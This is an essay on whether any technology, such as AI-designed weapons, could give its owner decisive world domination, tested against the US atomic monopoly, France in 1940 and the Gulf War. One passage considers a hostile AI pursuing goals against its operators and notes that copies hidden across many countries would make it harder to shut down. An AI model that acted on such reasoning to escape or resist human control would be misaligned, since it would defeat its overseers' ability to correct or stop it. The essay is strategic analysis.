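# What would make a technology decisive on its own against a technologically equipped world

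## What winning outright would take

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a lead over everyone else, in technology and other areas, that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in a post on the AI race by Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis). The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system acting for itself.

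Much thinking about AI policy rests on what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the "dominance doctrine". This is the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) will gain overwhelming power over all others. On this view, AI that does AI research opens a gap that rivals cannot close, then designs weapons that neutralise those rivals cheaply and at little risk. These weapons might include engineered pathogens, cyberattacks that knock out an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, huge coordinated drone swarms, and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that this belief drives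 an all-out race, which they consider a serious security risk for the United States.

Even if superintelligence is possible, the weapons might not be enough to win outright. To judge whether they would be, we need to know what they would have to do.

### Advantage, wonder weapon, decisive technology

Bostrom's definition counts "technological and other advantages" together, so a state might dominate the world through a combination of better AI, a bigger economy, more allies and a stronger army, even if no single invention would be enough. Later writers have tightened the definition. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also require the holder to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a test that is easier to check, which is whether an actor has the ability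 and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. Pimpale includes political will, which Bostrom leaves out, because a pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity and spared a chosen few might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy would use it.

A wonder weapon is a new weapon that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy institute, put it first on a list of five hard problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental work) would pose for national security. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on their joint paper, Mitre (2025) gave the example of a capability so good at finding and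 exploiting holes in enemy defences that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the victim cannot launch a cyberattack in return.

The example is more modest than the label suggests. A victim that has lost its cyber forces may still have its missiles and submarines. Mitre lists three consequences: an upset balance of power in key theatres, proliferation risks and a faster race. All are bad, but none amounts to world domination. Discussing slower shifts in national power, he also says that in the history of military innovation, those who can adopt a new technology have tended to gain more than those who reach the breakthrough first. If that holds for AI weapons, it counts against the idea of winning by invention.

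A narrower idea is a technology that is decisive on its own, meaning one that would give its owner lasting control over the outcome without an otherwise superior army, economy or alliance. The owner would still need some people, factories and electricity, as with any weapon, but its other strengths could be ordinary. A rough check is to ask whether the same side would have won without the technology, and whether a side weaker in everything else would win with it. Even the atomic bomb, when only the United States had it, is a hard case under this check.

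### Who is to be beaten, and what the winner could lose

Winning depends on what the technology's owner wants to do, and to whom. Disarming an opponent removes its ability to fight back. Coercion uses threats to influence the opponent's decisions and can leave its forces intact. Destruction means killing the population or wrecking the society. Pimpale borrows related terms from nuclear planning. A counterforce strike targets weapons and forces, a countervalue strike targets cities, food and industry, and a decapitation strike targets the leadership.

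Destruction is probably the easiest of the three, since the largest nuclear powers can already destroy a rival, but it benefits the owner least. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination "may be a much higher bar than (threat of) destruction", and the bar depends on the opponent, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

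The opponent may be one state, an alliance or all of humanity. Against one state, the technology's owner has to coerce only one government or find one arsenal. An alliance has several arsenals, and its surviving members may retaliate if one falls. Against all of humanity, disarming means reaching every government able to respond, including those nobody had considered opponents, and coercion means making all of them comply and keep complying. If the owner chose destruction instead, a few thousand survivors on remote islands would defeat an attempt at extinction but would hardly matter to an owner who only wanted to end organised resistance.

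A country that could destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an invader with swarms of AI-guided drones. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them on its enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, likewise said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones.

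Pimpale sets out several ways this check could fail. The victim's leaders might be dead or unwilling to retaliate. The attacker might destroy the victim's missiles and submarines before they launch, or have shelters and missile defences good enough to survive the retaliation. Or the attacker might be a dictator or a terrorist who does not care how many of his own people die. A decisive advantage has to make retaliation fail in at least one of these ways. Patell and Guest require only that the expected harm from retaliation fall below an unacceptable level, not that it be zero. For most governments, the loss of one city is probably well above that level.

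Existing arsenals are a poor deterrent against a hostile AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals against the people who run it, because it has no cities to lose. It needs electricity, chips, cooling, networks between its copies, and people to repair all of these. A threat to bomb a capital would matter to it only to the extent that the capital's inhabitants keep the power on. But the AI would also depend on its victims in a way that a hostile state does not. If it still needed human technicians, a pathogen that killed everyone would cause it to break down weeks or months later. Governments could also start by attacking data centres on their own soil without facing enemy air defences, though copies hidden in many countries would make it much harder to hurt the AI.

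### Six tests

A technology that fails any of the tests below may still be formidable, but its owner has to combine it with other strengths to win.

| Test | What the owner needs | What failure leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment | Enough working units in place before rivals react | A good design that rivals copy or answer while the factories are still tooling up |
| Scale | An effect on every target that matters | A local victory, with most of the opponent still in the fight |
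| Resistance to countermeasures | An effect that persists after defenders have studied it | A strong first blow, and weaker ones after it |
| Stealth | Preparations that rivals cannot see, or can see and cannot stop | A warning, which gives rivals time to disperse, shield themselves or strike first |
| Prevention of retaliation | Harm in return that the owner can bear | A weapon too dangerous to use except in desperation |
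| Holding the result | Control that outlasts the attack | A won battle, or a head start that rivals make up |

A brilliant idea still has to be manufactured quickly and at scale. Suppose, Fearon writes in Kreps and colleagues, that AGI works out how to make drone swarms work incredibly well. Somebody still has to build the plants and production processes, and a military then has to turn the product into something it can use. Each stage involves thousands of decisions and people who disagree about them. This argument is persuasive for a superintelligence that advises ordinary ministries and contractors, but weaker for an owner whose factories already run with few humans, because much of the friction Fearon describes is between people.

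The last test receives the least attention. Mateusz complains that advocates of an AI race mostly advise getting there first and say little about how the winner would turn a lead into lasting control. Being much more powerful has often not been enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. Iraq fits less well than the others, since the invasion did remove the government and the trouble came afterward. Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off attempts at contact. This example shows little about war, because outsiders have almost nothing to gain there and are unwilling to kill for it, but it does show how much the outcome depends on what the stronger side is willing to do to win.

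Even an undisputed lead may fade. Patell and Guest note that rivals might see American dominance as temporary if they expect to catch up in AI or find some other strategic advantage. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes first-mover economic gains that wear off from advantages that reinforce themselves. Amadori and colleagues raise a domestic risk as well, doubting that a state that won an AI race could be sure of its internal stability.

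### The timing condition

Several of the tests come down to a race between two clocks. One runs from the first act that defenders could notice to the moment when the effect is decisive. The other is the response time: how long defenders need to notice the weapon, devise a countermeasure and field it widely. The attack can be decisive only if

time to decisive effect < time to notice + time to devise + time to field.

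In an invented example, an attack takes 30 days. Defenders need 5 days to notice it, 20 to devise a countermeasure and 90 to field it, or 115 days in all, so the attack ends 85 days before the countermeasure is fully fielded. If fielding starts on day 25 and proceeds at a steady rate, defenders have protected about 6 percent of what they need to protect when the attack ends.

Now suppose that the countermeasure is a software update, or a change of habit such as staying indoors, and fielding takes 10 days. The response time is 5 + 20 + 10 = 35 days, so the attack still meets the condition by 5 days. But by day 30 defenders have already covered half of what they need to cover, so an attacker who needs nearly all of it has probably failed. The attack would no longer meet the condition if it ran a week late, or if defenders devised the countermeasure in 14 days instead of 20. The inequality overstates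 the attacker's chances because countermeasures begin to work before everyone has them.

The attacker's time is counted from the first noticeable act, so years of secret preparation don't add to it unless they leak. If a spy reports the programme 90 days before the attack begins, in enough detail for defenders to start work, the attacker's 30 days become 120, and even the slow defence, which takes 115 days, is ready in time. Pimpale's related measure, "breakout time", is how long someone must control a superintelligence before the advantage is theirs. A rogue employee might control one for a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup might control one for a few days.

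A government with missiles ready can retaliate faster than it can devise and field a defence, because it only has to notice the attack, decide who is responsible and give the order. In the example above, it could do so soon after day 5. A weapon that takes 30 days to work must therefore disable the victim's forces early or leave the victim unsure whom to blame. Threats of punishment lose their force when nobody knows whom to punish, and such uncertainty is plausible. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, on attacks against AI projects, Karl Mueller stresses how hard it could be to attribute a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination.

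### Many targets at once

Some aims require success everywhere. If an attacker must disable *n* targets and each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of disabling all of them is *p*ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows. With 100 targets and a 99 percent chance at each, the attacker disables all of them about 37 percent of the time. With a 95 percent chance at each, that drops to about 0.6 percent, and five targets survive on average. To have a 90 percent chance of disabling all 100, the attacker would need each attempt to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

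In the nuclear version of this requirement, from Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could incapacitate all other states' arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Each additional nuclear power adds an arsenal that the state would have to disable. For this reason, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani think a first strike that was 95 percent effective would leave the stakes unchanged, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed them.

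An attacker has two ways round the rule. One is to attack each target twice. If each attempt independently has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance is 99.75 percent per target and about 78 percent for all 100, but the defender may notice the first attempt before the second. The other way is to find a weakness that all the targets share, such as the same software, so that one method defeats them together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. In the extreme case, the chance of total success is *p*, however many targets there are. But a method that fails at one target for a shared reason will fail at all of them, and defenders can break this dependence by making their systems different from one another.

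Either way, the attacker has to know *p* and may have no good way to find it out. Fearon calls a disarming strike "one off" and untestable. A planner can run simulations, but they rest on assumptions about the enemy that only the real attack would test. A better AI might produce better simulations, but its owner would still struggle to tell whether they were more accurate or only gave more confident estimates.

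### Weapons that work only while secret

Some capabilities still work after they are announced. The United States' nuclear weapons are no less frightening because everyone knows about them. Other capabilities work only while opponents are unaware of them, such as a flaw in a rival's software that the rival would fix if it found out. Pimpale calls the two kinds public and covert. *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, from the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective.

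Whether a capability is public or covert determines which aims it can serve. An owner can coerce with a public capability, perhaps without ever using it, but a covert one is useless for threats that name it, because the threat tells the victim what to fix. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the security scholars Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that states in long peacetime rivalries must choose between revealing a secret capability for political gain and hiding it to protect its value in war. They argue that states are more willing to reveal it when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could respond with countermeasures. Governments sometimes make this choice deliberately, and Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among its cases.

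Secrecy is an awkward basis for winning outright. Pimpale argues that covert capabilities tend to do more harm, since their owner gains nothing from them without using them. A surprise attack can disarm an opponent if it reaches every target in time. It cannot by itself keep the world in check afterwards, because the first use reveals the weapon to everyone it missed, and they can begin to respond. So the owner needs either a second weapon that works even when others know about it, or a first strike so complete that nobody is left to respond.

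## The atomic bomb during the American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. No other case in history comes as close to a technology being decisive on its own. Pimpale treats these years and the early 1950s as a close analogue to being first with superintelligence. The United States used the bomb twice, in a war it was already winning, and then found it surprisingly hard to gain anything from its monopoly.

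### Japan's surrender

Japan had nearly lost by the summer of 1945. American submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports, and its fighters and guns could do little against the bombers that burned one city after another. *Why Japan Surrendered* (Cook, 2011) describes failing war production and a starving population. That spring, the head of the US Army Air Forces asked General Curtis LeMay, who ran the firebombing, when the war would end. LeMay's staff counted the cities left to burn, and he answered September 1.

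Japan's government still fought on. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes that defeat and surrender are different, and that surrender takes political will. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union, until then neutral towards Japan, invaded Japanese-held Manchuria, and a few hours later the United States bombed Nagasaki. Emperor Hirohito intervened on 10 August to accept the Allied terms with one condition, and again on 14 August to accept them without conditions.

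Historians disagree about whether Hiroshima or the Soviet attack did more to bring about Japan's surrender. Asada Sadao and Richard Frank argue that Hiroshima did. Asada argues that the bomb came as a surprise and threatened the home islands directly, while the army had half expected an attack in distant Manchuria. Frank points to the army's plan for a last battle on the beaches, which was meant to inflict such heavy losses that the Americans would offer better terms. In his view, the Soviet attack left this plan intact because the army had already written off Manchuria, but the bomb undermined it because an enemy with such a weapon had no need to land. Prime Minister Suzuki said much the same in December 1945.

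Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, gives the Soviet attack more weight. Japan's leaders had been hoping that Moscow would mediate a peace, and they still hoped so after Hiroshima. On 7 August the foreign minister, Togo, cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press for an answer. The Supreme War Council, which had to settle the matter, did not meet until the morning of 9 August, after the invasion had ended any chance of mediation. Admiral Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, later told American interrogators that the Soviet entry had done more than the bombs to hasten surrender. Ward Wilson argues in *The Winning Weapon?* that mediation or a last battle could still have worked after Hiroshima, but that the Soviet invasion made both impossible.

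Hasegawa's chronology is weaker evidence than it looks. In one account, which he prefers, Suzuki ordered the council meeting on the evening of 8 August, after a physicist had reported on the Hiroshima bomb and before Tokyo heard of the Soviet invasion. The delay in calling the meeting may show only that the government was slow to find out what had hit Hiroshima. The testimony is also doubtful. Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, said the bomb alone could have ended the war, but Hasegawa distrusts him because Kido worked to build a legend around the emperor's decision. Frank distrusts Toyoda because he spoke years afterwards. According to the Nuclear Museum, Hirohito's surrender speech to the public cited the atomic bomb but not the invasion, while his later message to the troops mentioned the invasion.

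Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or Soviet entry into the war caused Japan's surrender, but the question here does not depend on the answer. Hasegawa thinks that Soviet entry alone might have brought surrender before 1 November 1945 and that the bombs alone would not have, though he denies that either was a knock-out punch. If Asada and Frank are right that the bomb was decisive, it ended a war that the United States was already winning, sooner and perhaps with far fewer American deaths. The United States would very probably have won without it, and two bombs in Japanese hands would not have saved Japan. American leaders had not counted on the bomb alone. According to *Learning from Truman's Decision*, General Marshall advised President Truman that Soviet entry might well be the decisive blow.

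Toyoda also told his interrogators that he had doubted whether the Americans could drop such bombs "at frequent intervals", partly because the material was hard to get. Most Americans did not know how close he was to the truth.

### Thirteen bombs

The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

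| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Weapons, Gartner | Total explosive power in megatons (official) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The two series differ by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, but in both the arsenal is tiny for the first two years and grows quickly from 1948. The 13 weapons of 1947, at about 20 kilotons each, had less combined explosive power than one large hydrogen bomb of the 1950s.

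Even these numbers overstate the arsenal, because most of the weapons were unassembled parts. According to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few bombs they had, and technical trouble threatened for a time to close part of the Hanford reactor complex, which made the plutonium. Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947, and someone in the room remembered that he "looked grim and gray". Planners then thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. By the official count, the United States passed that number in 1951, two years after it lost the monopoly.

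The bombs were also hard to deliver. They were too big for an ordinary bomber, and converting the first B-29 by hand took more than 6,000 man-hours, according to the Nuclear Museum. David Rosenberg (1983), in *The Origins of Overkill*, counted only about thirty converted B-29s as late as 1948, all in one unit in New Mexico. Assembling a single bomb took 39 men more than two days. The B-36, which could reach the Soviet Union from America, was not fully in service until 1951, so the bombers would have had to fly from bases in allied countries.

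### The Harmon Report

By late 1948 enough atomic bombs were on the way that the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the weapons would achieve. The Joint Chiefs appointed six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949) examined the opening phase of the current war plan, code-named TROJAN, which called for about 30 days of attacks, mainly with atomic bombs, on 70 target areas in Soviet cities. The officers were told to assume that every bomb would reach its target. A separate study was to examine whether the bombers would get through.

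On that generous assumption, they expected the Soviet Union to temporarily lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would quickly run short. As many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities would die, and another 4 million would be hurt. The attack would not make the Soviet government capitulate or critically weaken its hold on the people. Most Soviet citizens would conclude that their government's propaganda about foreign powers had been right and would fight harder. This seems a fair guess, since the Soviet Union had just survived a German invasion that killed, by the usual estimates, 27 million of its people.

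The planners' biggest problem was that the bombing would not seriously slow the first Soviet advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Soviet armies would weaken later, as they used up fuel and equipment, but the committee could not say when, because nobody knew how much the Soviets had stored. This matters for the timing condition in the last section, because the bombs would land within a month but might not weaken the Red Army at the front until after it had reached Paris.

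The committee that wrote the report valued the bomb highly but denied that it would win a war by itself. It called the bomb the only means of quickly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet capacity to make war, thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending", and wanted the country to be able to deliver as many as possible. The Joint Chiefs added that the damage to selected industries such as oil would be well above the average. But the bomb's full benefit depended on prompt use of the other armed forces, and the United States had demobilised most of those after 1945.

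For most of the monopoly, the United States also had too few bombs to carry out even the attack that Harmon's committee judged insufficient. The plan's seventy target areas needed at least seventy bombs, and by the official count the United States had 50 in 1948.

### What the monopoly won in bargaining

A weapon too weak to win a war can still frighten people, and in September 1945 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible. Their foreign minister, Molotov, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had one in his pocket, and conceded very little. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia.

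The Berlin blockade was the most direct test of the monopoly. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which held more than two million people deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, even though the United States was the only nuclear power. Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a signal, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. He did not threaten to use the bomb or send an armed convoy. The Western allies supplied the city by air for almost eleven months, and Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

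The monopoly may have helped a little. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down, and one plausible reason is fear of war with a nuclear power. But if the Americans had believed that the bomb gave them control of events, they could have sent a convoy of trucks to Berlin by road. They did not, because they feared that the Red Army, which was much larger than their own forces in Germany, would stop the convoy and force them to choose between backing down and a world war.

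Part of the trouble was that a nuclear threat was out of proportion to almost everything in dispute. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over rail traffic was not believable, and Stalin could choose moves too small to justify a nuclear attack. Bluffing about the arsenal was also risky, because spies inside the American bomb project had been passing its secrets to Moscow since the war.

### Preventive war

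Some argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let an unfriendly power make atomic weapons, and would destroy its capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed that such thinking was much more common among American officers and officials than people later remembered, and that it lasted until about 1954. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) asks why a country with such a weapon let its main rival get one.

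One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union was moral and political. A democracy that had condemned Pearl Harbor would have had to begin a war by killing millions of civilians, and Truman said publicly in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The military case was also poor. If the Harmon committee was right, an attack would have brought the Red Army into Western Europe without making Moscow surrender. There also seemed to be no hurry. In 1948 and 1949 American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested theirs in August 1949. Hewlett and Duncan record in *Atomic Shield* that the Americans detected the test and decided to announce it in September.

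It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most, since they all favored the same decision. The early 1950s are more informative. The Soviet Union then had a bomb but few ways of delivering it to America, and the American arsenal had grown enormously, yet the United States still decided against attacking. President Eisenhower objected, in words quoted by Pimpale, that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

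### The six tests

| Test | The bomb against the Soviet Union | How long it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment | Too few bombs for the 70 target areas | Until 1949, or until 1951 if 400 bombs were needed |
| Scale | Most industry and the armies survive | The whole monopoly |
| Resistance to countermeasures | Unknown, since slow bombers had to get past Soviet air defences | Nobody tried it |
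| Stealth | Passed: the Soviets knew about the bomb and could not stop its production | Did not fail |
| Prevention of retaliation | No Soviet bomb, but a Red Army able to overrun Western Europe | The whole monopoly |
| Holding the result | The Soviets copied the weapon | The lead lasted four years |

The United States did not need to hide the bomb to protect its production, because the Soviet Union could not stop it. This helped the United States less than one might expect, since knowing that a bomb was possible, and roughly how to build it, helped the Soviet Union make its own. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer range and greater accuracy as later American advances that the Soviet Union also eventually matched, before the United States could take advantage of any of them.

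Someone who believes a single weapon can be decisive has a good reply to this table. The bomb was not decisive because the United States made too few and was unwilling to use them, and neither has to be true of the next owner of a new weapon. The American arsenal of 1954 had about 80 times the explosive power of the 1949 one. Had it existed in 1947, the estimate of 30 to 40 percent would be no guide. The Harmon committee noted that further attacks could deepen the industrial losses, so a government that did not mind the deaths could have kept bombing as fast as Hanford made plutonium. A superintelligence that designed the factory along with the weapon might never go through a year with only thirteen bombs.

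This reply is right about the scale of destruction. With a few hundred more bombs, an American president as ruthless as Stalin might well have wrecked the Soviet Union as an industrial power. The reply is less convincing about control, because someone would still have had to keep the bases in Britain, drive the Red Army out of Europe, and send inspectors across the largest country on earth to make sure nobody was building reactors. Those tasks take an army, an economy and allies, which a technology that is decisive on its own should not need.

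A ruthless United States would have done better to destroy Soviet cities one at a time until Moscow admitted inspectors than to attempt conquest. Japan may have surrendered to something like this, though it was already beaten and had no ally left. Harmon's committee expected bombing to harden Soviet resistance, but the Joint Chiefs warned that nobody could firmly evaluate such psychological effects, and no one ever learned how the Soviets would have responded.

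## Whether a weapon or an army won in France, Kuwait and Mexico

The United States had a large army and economy as well as the atomic bomb, so the bomb's own contribution is hard to isolate. People often credit technology for three other victories: tanks for Germany's defeat of France in 1940, precision weapons for America's defeat of Iraq in 1991, and steel and horses for Spain's defeat of the Aztecs. The question is again whether the same side would have won without the technology.

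### France, 1940

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Tanks alone do not explain the German victory, because Germany had neither more tanks than its opponents nor better ones. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, counts 2,439 German tanks against 3,254 French ones, and France's allies had nearly a thousand more. About 60 percent of the German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon. France's heavy Char B1 bis had armour 60 millimetres thick, which the standard German anti-tank gun could barely pierce. On 16 May one of them drove through the village of Stonne, destroyed 13 German tanks and returned with about 140 hits on its armour, none of which had gone through.

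The French tank was much worse than the German one except in a one-on-one fight. Its commander sat alone in the turret and had to load, aim and fire the gun while directing his crew. Most French tanks had no radio, so officers signalled with flags or climbed out and walked over to each other. Nearly every German tank had at least a radio receiver, and the better models had three men in the turret, so a German commander could redirect a whole company by voice while his gunner kept firing.

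Radio alone does not explain the German victory, because France made radios too and could have put them in its tanks. The French army saw less need for them because it had trained for a slow, centrally controlled battle in which orders came down by telephone. The Germans had trained junior officers to act on their own judgement, and radio made that training much more useful.

French deployment did at least as much damage. The high command expected the main attack in Belgium and sent its best mobile divisions there, while seven of Germany's ten tank divisions drove through the Ardennes forest to the river Meuse. At Sedan, poorly trained reservists held the far bank. German aircraft bombed them for most of 13 May. The bombing destroyed few bunkers, but it cut telephone lines and drove many gunners from their guns. Robert Doughty, in *The Breaking Point*, credits the crossing to infantry and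 engineers, who paddled over in rubber boats. The tanks followed by bridge that night. A French counterattack ordered that evening did not start until the next morning, after German tanks had arrived to meet it.

If the two armies had swapped tanks on 9 May, Germany would probably still have won. Surprise also mattered, since few French generals expected so many tanks in the Ardennes. Frieser also argues that Germany had no fully developed doctrine of lightning war, and that commanders such as Heinz Guderian improvised much of the campaign by going beyond their orders.

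### Kuwait, 1991

The Gulf War is a better case for technology. After Iraq occupied Kuwait, a US-led coalition bombed the Iraqi army for about six weeks and then destroyed it in a four-day ground campaign. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the 1967 war was more than ten times higher, and Germany's in Poland and France was more than twenty times higher. Most published forecasts had overestimated the coalition's losses by more than a factor of ten.

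Biddle, an American defence analyst, thought many officers had misread the 1991 Gulf War when they concluded that precision weapons and better information had brought about a "revolution in military affairs". About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than a quarter of theirs. At least 600 of the surviving tanks were in units that fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Better American tanks could not explain the result either, because the US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the Army lost of its new M1A1s.

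His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, a US cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade in defensive positions. One troop, with nine tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the whole battle, and their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

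The Iraqis had made serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward observation posts sent no warning, and nobody recognized the silence as a sign of trouble. Air power indirectly made this worse. Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft targeted tanks, so they stayed out of their own, and when the first tank shells landed, some apparently mistook them for an air raid and ran to the shelters.

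To separate these causes, Biddle used a computer simulation of the battle that the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses had built from detailed records. He changed the Iraqi errors and the American advantages and reran the simulation. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi errors | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bad positions and no warning (as in 1991) | Thermal sights and control of the air (as in 1991) | 2 |
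| No warning | Both | 5 |
| Bad positions | Both | About 2 |
| Neither | Both | Almost 50 |
| Bad positions | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Bad positions and no warning | Control of the air only | 16 |
| Bad positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

The attackers lost two vehicles when the Iraqi errors and the American technology were both present, almost 50 without the errors, and 40 without the two technologies. Biddle concludes that skill and technology multiplied each other's effect. Thermal sights can find a tank through a sandstorm from 2,000 metres, but only if it is above ground. American skill mattered too, since the attackers lost more than 25 vehicles when Biddle gave them all their other advantages but let their formation string out on the march.

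The table is less reassuring for defenders than this conclusion suggests. Correcting only one of the two Iraqi errors saved almost nothing, and the defence did much damage only when it avoided both. Against a sufficiently advanced attacker, a competent army that makes one serious error may do little better than an incompetent one. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one battle in one model, and the model gave the Iraqis American-level skill in everything except the two errors.

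Biddle (1997), *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answers critics who gave technology or general troop quality more weight than he did. The political scientist Daryl Press argued that better weapons and better soldiers would each have been enough alone. He pointed to Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi counterattack without loss, and to Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired from very close range and still did little harm to the M1A1s. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan did not have to assault prepared positions, which normally brings much heavier losses than defending. He estimated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi Al Batin scored only four to eleven hits between them, and even this poor shooting knocked out four M1A1s. Thomas Keaney put more emphasis on air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed "situation awareness", American crews' much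 better knowledge of where everyone was.

Press and Biddle were partly explaining different things. Biddle asked why so few coalition soldiers died, while Press asked why the victory was so one-sided. Press's question bears more directly on whether a technology can win by itself. If Press is right that superior equipment would have been enough, a single large technical lead looks more promising. Biddle's best evidence against this comes from the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where units with M1A1s regularly lost mock battles to a skilled home team simulating Soviet-type tanks. The home team knew the ground far better than a real enemy might, but it was not winning with better weapons. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, also called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" and credited the training and equipment of the ground troops, as well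 as Iraq's poor timing.

Nobody in this dispute thought Iraq might have won. The coalition had far more troops in the theatre and the economies of the richest countries behind it. Technology and Iraqi errors kept the coalition's losses very low, which matters to a government deciding whether to start a war. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power, so the victory did not give the United States lasting control over Iraq.

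### Skill as the scarce resource

Biddle extended the argument to the whole twentieth century in *Military Power* (2004). *Transformation* (Owens, 2006) reports its argument that firepower has been so deadly since about 1900 that an army survives only by reducing its exposure to it. By 1918 armies had learned to do this through cover, dispersal, small units that move on their own initiative, and close cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery, with reserves held in depth behind the front. Biddle calls this the "modern system" and argues that armies that master it suffer much less from an opponent's better weapons. Many armies never master it, partly because dictators are reluctant to trust junior officers with so much freedom.

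Biddle tested his theory on three cases chosen to favour the rival explanations, which rest on numbers and technology. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines on the Somme in the Michael offensive, after years in which almost no attack had broken through. In July 1944 the British failed to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood, despite a great advantage in tanks and aircraft. The third case was the Gulf War. Biddle then turned to statistics on past wars and to more simulations, and Owens judges that Biddle's theory did better than its rivals throughout.

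Owens's main objection is that Germany fought more skilfully than its enemies in both world wars and lost both, because the Allies had more resources and German leaders made bad strategic choices. Skill is therefore no more decisive on its own than technology. It can win a battle and sometimes, as in 1940, a campaign, but a large opponent that survives the first defeats has time to learn and expand its war production.

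### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

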